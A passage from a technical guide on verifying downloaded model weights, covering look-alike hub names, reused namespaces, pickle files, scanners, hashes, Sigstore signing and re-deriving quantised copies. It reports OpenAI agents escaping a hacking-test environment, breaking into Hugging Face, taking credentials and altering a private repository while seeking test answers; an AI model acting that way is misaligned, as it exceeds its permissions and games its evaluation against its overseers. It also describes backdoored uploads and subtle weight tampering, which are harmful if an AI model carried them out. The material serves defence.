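4. Choose one revision of the files and record its full identifier.
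5. Choose files in a format that holds only data, and do not let the repository's own code run.
6. Download the files once, to storage the company controls, and make every later copy from there.

The link in step 2 has to go from the developer's site to the hub. A link from the hub to the developer's site isn't evidence that the page is genuine, because an impostor can also link to the real company and copy its logo and description.

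A verified mark generally means that the hub has checked who controls the account, for example by confirming that the account holder controls the company's email domain. Hubs set their own rules, so the team should look up what the mark means on the hub it is using. A missing mark proves little, since a small developer may never have applied for one. The mark applies to the account, not to each file, so anyone who steals the account's password or access token can upload files under the mark.

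The record should include the date, the page where the team found the link, the account and model names, the revision, and the list of files with their sizes. The sizes also allow a quick check. A 16-bit copy of this model should be about 140 gigabytes, so a repository of a few megabytes cannot contain the weights.

### Hubs compared with distributors

The places that offer a model roughly match the tiers of sellers for parts:

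| Source of the model | Nearest equivalent for parts | What the team still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own website | Original manufacturer | That the web address is the real one |
| Developer's official hub account | Authorised distributor | That the developer links to it, and which revision to use |
| Cloud provider's catalogue | Distributor whose authority may not cover every product | Where the provider got the files, and when |
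| The company's own mirror | Its own locked stockroom | Who made the copy, and from which revision |
| A stranger's re-upload | Broker on the open market | Everything |

The comparison is weakest for the hub, which has none of an authorised distributor's duties. It usually hosts whatever its users upload, subject to a content policy. In this respect it is closer to Amazon or eBay, where Onur Aksoy ran his storefronts.

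Hubs also openly host altered models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safety restrictions. An altered copy can appear in the same search results as the original.

A model file re-uploaded by a stranger is safe to treat as the developer's file if its digest matches that of the developer's release. Buyers can never trust a chip from a broker to the same degree.

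### Look-alike names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name, a slash and a model name. Each account name is unique, but any account can use any model name, so the account name is the part to check.

OpenAI published the model openai/privacy-filter on Hugging Face in April 2026. By early May, someone had copied its description word for word to Open-OSS/privacy-filter and included a program that stole information from people's computers. The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within about 18 hours and showed some 244,000 downloads. HiddenLayer, a security company, identified the program on 7 May, and Hugging Face disabled the repository soon afterwards. Anyone who started from OpenAI's website would have avoided the copy, but someone who chose by popularity might well have downloaded it. Download counts are also poor evidence that a model is genuine,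 because a script can download the same file thousands of times.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a cruder case from November 2026, in which a new account offered "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", named after a model family from Meta. The files contained a program for stealing credentials and no weights. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded another model without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for this one. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog, the company that investigated, found no sign of a real victim. Checking the file sizes would have exposed both uploads, but it would not expose an impostor who copied the real weights and changed only a small file.

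### Abandoned account names

A model name that belonged to the real publisher last year can belong to someone else now. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account's name. The new owner can upload a different model under the old name, and any software that still requests that name will download it.

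This can happen in two ways, the first much easier to notice. If the developer deletes its account, downloads fail with a "not found" error until somebody else registers the name. If the developer first moves its models to another account, perhaps after a merger, the hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one. Downloads keep working, so users have no reason to update the old name in their code. Once a stranger registers that name, the redirect stops and users download the stranger's files instead.

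Saraf and Balassiano found models listed under reusable names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered one abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a model with a hidden backdoor under it, which gave them access to the machines that ran the model on each service. They removed the backdoors after the demonstration. Kaggle, another Google site, also listed models with reusable names. Thousands of open-source code repositories, including some popular ones, mentioned such names, but this does not mean that anyone had attacked them.

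Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for orphaned models and blocked those it found. They still considered the general risk unsolved when they published in September 2025. A team that uses a cloud catalogue should therefore ask which hub account and revision each model came from.

The team should search its code for every model name, including those in default settings and comments, and open each one on the hub to look for the warning signs. It should replace any name that leads to an error, redirects to a different account, or belongs to an account created after the model's release.

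### Pinning a revision

Even the right account can supply different files from one day to the next. A Hugging Face model is a Git repository, which keeps every past version of its files. Each saved version, or commit, has a 40-character identifier that Git calculates from the contents and history. A branch, such as "main", is a label for the latest commit, and it moves to the new commit whenever the developer uploads something.

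Software that downloads a model by name alone gets whatever the main branch contains at that moment. If the team installs the model on ten servers over a week and the developer corrects the chat template on the third day, some servers will format conversations differently from the others without any error appearing. A malicious upload through a stolen account would spread the same way.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning the download to one commit. In Hugging Face's software, the user puts the commit's identifier in the "revision" setting. A version label such as "v1.0" is not as good, because the account's owner can move it to another commit. Pinning also helps if a stranger has taken over an abandoned name and uploaded different files, because the pinned commit will not exist there and the download should fail.

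Pinning a revision fixes the files but does not show that they were right in the first place. Git normally calculates its identifiers with SHA-1, an older hash function with known weaknesses, so the team should still compare SHA-256 digests. Pinned files also miss genuine corrections, so someone has to review new revisions from time to time, see which files changed and decide whether to move the pin.

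### Checkpoint files that can run code

Some checkpoint formats hold only data. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores the weights as plain numbers, and Kellas and colleagues note that it has passed independent security audits. GGUF, which people often use to run language models on smaller machines, is also a data format.

Pickle, by contrast, is Python's built-in way of saving objects as instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so a malicious file can do damage as soon as someone loads it, even if they never run the model.

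The format was still common in 2025 and 2026, although the two main counts are hard to compare:

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories counted | 16,661, of any age, in March 2025 | 10,023, created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Minimum popularity | 1,000 downloads a month | More than 1,000 downloads a month |
| How they identified pickle | File extensions | Hub scan results and further checks |
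| Share containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |

The second count comes from *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026). It probably shows that new models use pickle less, but pickle's share of the whole hub did not fall from 44.9% to 9.3% in a year, because the older repositories are still there. An official account does not guarantee a safe format. Qin and colleagues found pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, one of them with 7.2 million downloads a month.

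A recent 70-billion-parameter model will probably be available as safetensors, and the team should take that version if the developer published it. Hugging Face has a tool that converts pickle models to safetensors and offers the result to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change the owner can accept or ignore. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), owners had not merged 83.5% of these requests. A converted file in an unmerged request is not part of the developer's release, even though it appears on the developer's page.

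If only pickle is available, a restricted loader gives some protection. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has included one since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. The loader blocks any function not on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader would reject. Some software libraries switch the loader off for this reason, so the team should check that its own library has not.

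Safetensors does not protect against code elsewhere in the repository. Some models include Python files, which Hugging Face's Transformers library runs if the user sets "trust_remote_code" to true. The team should leave that setting off. If a model requires it, an engineer should first read the code at the pinned revision, then run it on an isolated machine.

### What scanners catch

Hubs and companies also scan pickle files for dangerous instructions without loading them. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified, Hugging Face's scan results labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The other 685 had no valid result.

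A third of the scanned files therefore carried a "caution" label, far too many for the label to be much use. Legitimate models often use the same functions as malicious ones. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). At that rate, if one file in 1,000 were malicious (an invented figure) and the scanner caught it, a user who scanned all 1,000 would also get about 250 false alarms. People who see that many false alarms tend to start ignoring the warnings.

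Scanners also miss things, or fail to finish. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, ran three open-source scanners on files they had built themselves. The files formed 135 groups, 70 malicious and 65 harmless:

| Scanner | Groups with a definite verdict | Malicious groups detected | Harmless groups wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 (100%) | 70 | 60 |
| Fickling | 110 (81.5%) | 60 | 50 |
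| ModelScan | 67 (49.6%) | 22 | 0 |

Every verdict ModelScan gave was correct, but it gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious groups. Someone who reads an unfinished scan as a clean one would have let all 48 through. ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious groups, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. Running all three scanners together detected no more than ModelAudit alone and produced the same 60 false alarms. Many of the harmless files had unusual custom contents, so the false-alarm rates on ordinary models could be much lower.

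Qin and colleagues have built a scanner that also looks at how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their tests and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the researchers assembled the test files themselves, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt to the scanner. The team should treat a warning or an unfinished scan as a reason not to load the file. A clean scan is weaker evidence of safety than a data-only format, and it does not establish who published the model.

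### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

All of this assumes that the hub delivers the files its users uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities, and it said on 21 July that the models had escaped the test environment and gone looking for the test's answers (OpenAI, 2026).

In its technical report in August, OpenAI said the agents had run commands on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and had taken full control of at least one server. They gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster, collected passwords and keys for other internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private code repository, but Hugging Face never merged or released the change.

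Hugging Face has reported no altered model files. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said the company had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host there). Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. The summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

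These statements are reassuring, but they come from the company that suffered the intrusion. Hugging Face said in its July disclosure that it had "verified clean" its own software packages and container images, which is a stronger claim than finding no evidence of tampering with models. It did not explain how it had checked the models. OpenAI did not say in its 21 July statement whether anyone had altered model files.

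The agents also held user credentials, which could have mattered more to downloaders than the servers. OpenAI reported that on 10 July one agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone with such a credential can upload files under the user's name without breaking into the hub, and the account will look the same as before.

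A team that downloaded its model around that time can compare its copy with a digest recorded before 9 July, the first date in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. The digest should come from outside the hub. A signature the developer made with a key kept off the hub would be better still.

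## Verifying a checkpoint with hashes and signatures

The team has now downloaded its 70-billion-parameter model and wants to know whether these are the files the developer released. This is much easier to check for files than for a chip. Laboratory tests can miss a good clone, and some destroy the chip, but hashing covers every bit of a file and leaves it unchanged. If the digest matches a reference value that the team has good reason to trust, it does not matter who delivered the file, even if it came from a stranger on a second-hand drive.

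The difficulty is in getting the reference value.

### Where to get a reference value

A digest published beside the file gives no protection against an intruder who can change both. Someone who adds a line to the chat template can hash the altered file and replace the old digest in well under a second. The digest can still reveal an incomplete download or a faulty drive.

A digest on the developer's own website is better than one on the hub, because an intruder would have to break into both sites. The benefit depends on how separate the two are. If one employee's laptop holds the passwords for both, a single theft is enough to compromise both.

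The team could also compare digests with another company that downloaded the same revision earlier. If the digests match, nobody changed the files between the two downloads. But if someone tampered with the files before the first download, both companies could have the same altered copy.

If the team cannot find an outside reference, it should still record the digests on the day of the download so that it can detect later changes to the company's own copies.

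Signatures make verification easier over time because the team can check all of a developer's signed releases with one public key or one known signer, instead of needing a new trusted digest for each release.

### Hashing 140 gigabytes

Suppose the developer has split the model's 140 gigabytes of weights into 30 files and added six small files, including the tokenizer, configuration and chat template. The team hashes all 36 files and compares the results with the developer's manifest, which lists each file in the release with its digest. At about 100 characters a line, the manifest is under 4 kilobytes, and it is the only thing the team has to get from a trusted source.

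At an assumed 500 megabytes a second, one processor core hashes the whole release in just under five minutes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. If each parameter took four bytes, that is about 250 megabytes a second, and hashing the 70-billion-parameter model at that speed would take about nine and a half minutes. Downloading the model over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about 19 minutes, so a single check at either speed would take no more than about half as long as the download.

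Hashing time matters more to a company that repeats the check whenever a server loads the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that on ordinary processors, this time grows in proportion to the model's size. The largest models exceed a terabyte. Hashing several files at once helps until the drive can't supply data any faster. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the GPU and measured speeds up to 269 times those of their processor-based baseline.

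A hash check detects changes far too small to notice in use. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, 0.0173 is stored as about 0.01733, and flipping the last bit changes it to about 0.01746. The model's answers would almost certainly look the same, but the file would have a completely different digest. The chance that a randomly damaged file keeps its original SHA-256 digest is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷.

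With invented digests, shortened to fit, part of a failed comparison might look like this:

| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest of the download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, file 16 of 30 | 51d3c2… | 51d3c2… | Match |
| Weights, file 17 of 30 | 9c41e7… | 2ab80f… | Changed |
| Configuration | e07f16… | No such file | Missing |
| A Python script | Not listed | 7730bd… | Extra |

The extra file is as much a failure as the changed one, because software may load or run it.

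A program should compare the full digests, because people who compare them by eye tend to look at the first few characters. The first eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who alters a small text file can keep changing its spaces until the first eight characters of its digest match the original's, which takes about seven minutes at ten million attempts a second.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

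The team could write its own scripts to do all this, but a standard format exists. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the file format two months later. A developer signs a model in four steps:

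1. The software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the results in a manifest.
2. It puts the manifest into a statement in a standard format called in-toto, which software developers already use for signed claims about programs.
3. It signs the statement with the developer's private key, so one signature covers the whole list.
4. It adds the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything in one small file called a bundle, normally named model.sig.

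Signing does not change the model's files, so it works with safetensors, GGUF or any other file format. To verify a download, the software first checks the signature on the statement. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the signed manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a two-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family. The signed model passes verification at first, but fails after its configuration file is deleted. The error reads "Signature mismatch", although the signature was intact and only the files had changed. Later versions of the software give more detail about the cause.

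A developer could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat notes that users could then mix files from different signed releases. For example, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. A signature over the whole manifest prevents that.

### Keys and short-lived certificates

The format leaves the choice of key to the developer. The options differ in what the team must know beforehand and in what a thief would have to steal:

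| How the developer signs | What the team needs from a trusted source | How a thief could sign as the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The public key | Copy the private key |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate | Copy the private key |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate and the developer's exact name | Copy the private key, or trick the authority |
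| Sigstore | The signer's login identity and the login service | Take over the login account |

The bundle may contain the developer's public key, but the team cannot rely on that copy, because an impostor would include their own key instead.

A developer who keeps a long-lived key can protect it in a hardware security device. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the manual for the signing software, explains how to use one. By default, the software uses Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free public signing service and removes the need for long-lived keys.

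Suppose a release engineer at the developer signs the model with Sigstore. The engineer logs in through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the signing software creates a new key pair in memory. It sends the public key and proof of the login to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, which returns a certificate linking that key to the engineer's email address. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to Evertrust, a security vendor. The software signs the model, discards the private key, and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.

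If the team downloads the model a year later, it can still verify the signature even though the certificate has expired, because the log's timestamp shows whether the engineer signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Overview* lists the verifier's checks: the signature must match the key in the certificate, the certificate must name the expected signer and come from Sigstore's authority, and the log must contain the entry.

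The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single digest is left. A proof that a log of about a million entries contains a particular entry needs only 20 digests. The verifier combines them with the entry's digest and checks that the result matches the log's published top digest.

Using Sigstore requires trusting Fulcio, which could issue a false certificate. The *security model* of PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, compares this to trusting the authorities that vouch for websites. Fulcio must publish its certificates in a separate log, where people can look for false ones.

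A hub can still send different models to different users if the developer, or a thief using its account, signs two versions and logs both. Google, which helped develop the model-signing software, therefore overstates the log's protection when it claims that the log makes this impossible. The protection also depends on everyone seeing the same log entries, and Sigstore's *Security model* says that misbehaviour by the log or the authority may go undetected if nobody else monitors them.

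### Naming the expected signer

To verify a model signed with Sigstore, the team runs a command like this:

```
model_signing verify MODEL_FOLDER \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity EXPECTED_SIGNER \
  --identity_provider EXPECTED_LOGIN_SERVICE
```

The last two lines are essential because anyone with a Google account can get a certificate and make a valid signature. An impostor could alter the model, sign it under their own email address, and upload it with a new bundle. The command would reject this model because the certificate names the wrong person. A script that only checked whether the signature was valid would accept it. So would a script that took the expected identity from the bundle itself, which is an easy mistake to make when automating the check for many models.

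The login service matters because some services may not check carefully who can claim an address. Sigstore's advice to end users says they must also decide which Sigstore installation to trust, since anyone can set one up. The software uses the public installation unless the user chooses another.

Many developers sign from an automated build system instead of a person's account. The signing identity is then the address of a build script. The team should specify the developer's own script, because accepting any signature from that build system would also accept files signed by its other users.

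The team needs a source for the right identity, just as it does for a digest. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* recommends that developers publish the identity where only trusted people can change it. It gives the example of the Python Software Foundation, which publishes a table listing the release manager's email address and login service for each Python release. It also calls a project's README file an excellent place to link to such information. But a model's README is normally on the hub with the weights, so the team should start from the developer's website in case an intruder with access to the hub account has changed the link.

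NVIDIA's instructions have a similar weakness. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from the online service for NGC, the NVIDIA catalogue that also supplies the models. An intruder with full control of that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A customer can reduce the risk by keeping the first certificate it downloads and asking NVIDIA about any change.

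### Stolen keys and accounts

If a thief copies a developer's long-lived private key, altered models signed by the thief will pass verification until users stop trusting that key. The developer has to warn users through a channel that the thief cannot block or imitate. Older releases also become suspect, because the thief can sign a file today and claim that it dates from last year. An independent timestamp can remove that doubt by showing that a release was signed before the theft.

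Sigstore's software discards each private key after use, so a thief targets the signer's login account instead. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees that the signer logged in under the stated identity at the time of signing, but not that the right person was using the account. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication, but a verifier cannot tell whether the signer uses it.

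A thief who uses the account leaves an entry in the log, which the developer may notice. Sigstore provides a program to monitor the log, but each developer has to set it up. Monitoring detects a forged release only after it has been signed, so an alarm the next morning comes too late for a team that downloaded the release in its first hour. Waiting a few days before installing a release is a simple precaution, unless the release fixes something urgent.

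Signing protects against someone who steals only the developer's hub password. The thief could upload files to the developer's official page but could not sign them, as long as the signing key or login is separate from the hub account.

Signing gives much less protection against someone inside the developer's systems. Google's case for signing assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an intruder changes the weights before the developer signs them, the signature will cover the altered weights.

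### Old releases and missing signatures

A signature on an old release stays valid. Suppose version 1.0 has a serious fault and the developer fixes it in version 1.1. An attacker who controls a mirror can keep offering version 1.0 with its original bundle, and verification will succeed because the developer did sign those files. The Sigstore certificate's expiry does not prevent this, because the certificate was valid when the engineer used it. An attacker can also substitute one of a developer's signed models for another, for instance by supplying a version without safety training in place of one that has it.

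The team can prevent this by deciding in advance which release it wants and recording a single digest for the whole model. Sigstore's *model transparency* describes a command that calculates this digest. The team also needs a trustworthy way to learn about new releases, because someone who controls its only source of news can hide version 1.1 indefinitely.

An attacker can also delete the signature. If the team treats unsigned models as normal, it will accept the altered files without a check. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, argues in its guidance that when a producer signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that producer's, but this is true only if the people who download models know that the producer signs everything and reject anything unsigned. The team should keep a list of developers that sign their models and treat a missing signature from any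 of them as a failed check.

### Files left out of the signature

Some companies sign the weights but not the small text files released with them, such as templates. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that unsigned templates can undo the protection that signed weights provide. Signing and checking every file in the release protects the templates too.

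A manifest of the whole folder does this by default, but the software allows exceptions. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 can ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. That helps when a download tool has left its own files there, but it would also let through a script an attacker had added. The signer can also leave out files. The bundle records which ones, and the verifying software can skip them automatically. The team should therefore read the list of signed files at least once per release and check that it includes the tokenizer, configuration, chat template and any code.

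The checking software can also have faults. In version 1.0, the command could report that verification had passed when it had failed, and it returned the code that tells other programs a command succeeded. An automated system that relied on this code would have accepted altered models. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. Anyone who sets up such a check should test it, as Red Hat did, on a copy with a file missing, to confirm that a bad model stops the process.

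### When to sign and when to check

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives the most detailed advice on fitting these checks into a company's work. It recommends that developers sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the files before publication. A second signature at publication can show that the model went through the approved release process. Anyone who converts or fine-tunes the model should sign the result as a new model.

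CoSAI recommends that a company using a model first check the signer against a written list of identities it accepts, then check the files. The company should verify the model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it. Its policy can include rules that a signature does not cover, such as a ban on pickle files.

CoSAI says hubs should verify signatures too, and could reject uploads with invalid signatures or files not listed in the manifest. This would catch some bad models before anyone downloaded them. Users would still need to check signatures themselves, because a compromised hub could falsely report that a model had been verified.

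CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature connects the files to their creator. At the second, signatures also connect a model to the models and other materials it came from. The third adds signed records of how the developer made the model, which a company can automatically check against its policies. The first level is enough to answer the team's questions about authenticity and integrity, so a small company doesn't need to wait until it can manage all three.

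CoSAI's guidance says that signing "completely eliminate[s]" the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is true only for users who verify every file against the right identity, and a distributor could still supply an old release. CoSAI also recommends the OpenSSF format, which is a reasonable choice, but the recommendation is not independent. Mihai Maruseac of Google, who leads the OpenSSF project, co-edited the guidance, and other contributors to the format also worked on the guidance.

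### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major hub to offer signatures. Customers can look for a "Signed" badge or download the signature and verify it themselves. The catalogue may also include models from other publishers, which this commitment doesn't cover.

An NVIDIA signature shows that NVIDIA released the files, not that it made the model. For example, NVIDIA has signed a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature does not show whether those files are the same as Meta's, but a customer could check by comparing their digests with digests from Meta.

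IBM signs models in its Granite family with Sigstore and publishes the exact command for checking them, including the expected identity. IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face let users sign commits but had no stated policy on signing. When the OpenSSF software came out in April 2025, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggested that Hugging Face and Kaggle could build it into their upload process. There is little sign that either has done so, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (October 2026) still cites NVIDIA's catalogue as the example of signed models.

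Developers can upload a bundle to any hub, so some may sign their models even where the hub has no built-in support for signing. But the number who do is unknown, and the total number of models is very large. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face alone.

Sigstore points out that signatures do nothing for security if nobody verifies them, but nobody appears to have measured how many people verify the models they download. Verification happens on the user's computer, so hubs have no record of it. NVIDIA could get a rough upper limit by comparing signature downloads with model downloads, because customers fetch the two with separate commands. That figure would include people who downloaded a signature and never checked it.

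The team's model therefore probably has no signature, so the team will probably have to rely on digests from the developer's website or from earlier downloads. After checking the files as well as it can, the team can sign its own manifest and set its servers to accept only models with the company's signature. This protects the approved copy from later changes but doesn't add evidence about who made the model.

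## Verifying quantised, converted and fine-tuned copies

The team's accelerator card is too small for the developer's 16-bit weights, so it will probably run a quantised copy, which the developer's digests and signature do not cover. Many people are in the same position. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a measurement that found 155,423 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, a program for running language models locally, usually from quantised files. The count excludes private installations.

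The volunteer who made the copy could sign it. The signature would identify the volunteer, but it would not show that they had started from the developer's weights or converted them honestly, because a converter who planted a backdoor could also produce a valid signature.

To show that a copy came from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and check that the result has the same digest as the published copy. This method, called re-derivation, works only if the same inputs always produce the same bytes, and with quantisation they often don't.

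### Why honest conversions differ

The GGUF format stores quantised weights in small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight has a short code that the software multiplies by the scale to approximate the original weight. In a simplified version with a scale of 0.0050, the best code for a weight of 0.0173 is 3, which gives back 0.0150. With a scale of 0.0049, the best code is 4, which gives back 0.0196. A slight change in the scale can therefore change the codes.

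The quantising software searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error in each block. This involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors round the product before adding c, while others do both operations together and round once at the end, which programmers call floating-point contraction.

Suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding that before subtracting gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. Real computers keep more digits, so the difference is far smaller, but it can still change which scale the search picks when two are almost equally good. The software then writes different bytes even though nobody has tampered with anything.

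In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai quantised one model on two computers, one with an x86 processor (the usual kind in servers) and one with an Arm processor. Both used the same release of llama.cpp, the main software for making GGUF files. The two computers produced different results in three of the four formats tested. All four matched when Liu and Tsai switched off floating-point contraction, which combines a multiplication and an addition into one operation.

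### None of 198 popular copies

Liu and Tsai also measured how many published copies an outsider could re-derive. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. For one file from each, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed the source weights, the version of the quantising software, any calibration data, and the computer environment that produced the file.

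None of the 198 repositories disclosed all four items. This was partly unavoidable because GGUF has no field for the environment, so Liu and Tsai searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for each repository. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, processor type or contraction setting. In 148 of the repositories, only the environment was missing.

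The result does not mean that the copies are wrong, or even that nobody could reproduce them. To find out, Liu and Tsai tried to re-derive eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. All came from one publisher, who had released the 16-bit source files and the calibration data. The table shows how many tensors (the separate tables of numbers that make up the weights) matched exactly on an x86 computer:

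| Model | Tensors | 4-bit file, from the card alone | 4-bit file, with the recipe | 8-bit file, from the card alone | 8-bit file, with the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 441 | 341 | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 339 | 170 | 170 | 339 | 339 |

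The recipe lists the format used for each tensor. The model cards gave only a label such as "Q4_K_M", which stands for a standard mixture of formats, but the publisher had stored some tensors of the Qwen3.5 models at higher precision than that mixture uses. Liu and Tsai read the actual recipe from the published files.

The other missing setting was contraction. That release of llama.cpp leaves contraction off by default on x86, so the setting made no difference to the Qwen3.5 files there. On Arm, the 4-bit files could match only with contraction switched off. With both settings right, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on Arm. In two of the Arm failures, only one tensor differed, because its blocks of zeros had different codes for the same value.

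The file that failed on both was made with an older software release, which adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. None of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the file. Re-deriving a file by trial and error can therefore work for recent files, but a failure does not show that anyone cheated. The trial covered only one publisher, so the share of all popular copies that would match after a search is unknown.

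### What the converter has to record

A converter who wants others to be able to check a copy should publish a signed manifest with these entries:

| Entry | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the source weights | To start from the same file |
| Format of every tensor | The label on the copy does not settle it |
| Calibration file and its digest | A recalculated one may differ |
| Quantiser release, compiler, processor type and contraction setting | Each can change the bytes |
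| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | They are inside the GGUF file too |
| Digest of the finished copy | To compare with the new result |

The calibration file, or importance matrix, contains statistics collected by running the model on sample text. These statistics indicate which weights need to be stored most accurately. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, and its values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.006%. Quantising with the recalculated file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A checker therefore needs the converter's own file. The manifest identifies that file, but doesn't show whether it was a sensible or honest choice.

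The source weights in the manifest may also be the converter's own 16-bit GGUF file, so a complete check has to go back to the developer's release. Changing the format without reducing the precision seems easier to repeat. In the one case Liu and Tsai tested, converting the developer's safetensors files reproduced the publisher's 16-bit GGUF exactly.

Software developers have already solved much of this problem for ordinary programs. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code in the recorded environment gets the same program, bit for bit. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can be reproduced this way. Many differences between builds are details such as dates and folder names, which developers can remove without affecting the program. The differences between quantised models can't be removed this way because they are in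 the weights, so the converter has to either record the environment or stop it from affecting the result.

Switching contraction off does much to achieve the second. In one test it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, within the margin of error. The llama.cpp project had received a proposal to switch contraction off by default, but had not adopted it as of September 2026.

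### Why a tolerance is weaker than an exact match

A checker who cannot reproduce the exact bytes might accept a copy whose weights are close enough, which would catch clumsy tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an honest conversion on a different processor changed about 0.2% of the weights in a 4-bit copy, mostly by tiny amounts. Changing a weight's code by one step typically moved the weight about 20 times as far.

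But the checker has to allow for every environment an honest converter might have used. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker who spread small changes evenly could make about two million of them and still pass. Liu and Tsai then made changes aimed at one particular word, all small enough to pass. In two of three trials, the model's next word changed as intended. For instance, it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Requiring an exact match would have exposed all these changes.

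Checking a random sample of blocks, like opening a few chips from a large lot, can miss a small number of alterations. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the checker would have to re-derive about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one that was altered. If the attacker altered only one block, the checker would have to re-derive 95% of the model for the same chance.

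### Three ways to get a smaller copy

The team can quantise the signed original itself. Qwen, the model family from Alibaba, has documentation that describes the two steps, which for a 4-bit copy look like this:

```
python convert-hf-to-gguf.py MODEL_FOLDER --outtype bf16 --outfile model-BF16.gguf
./llama-quantize model-BF16.gguf model-Q4_K_M.gguf Q4_K_M
```

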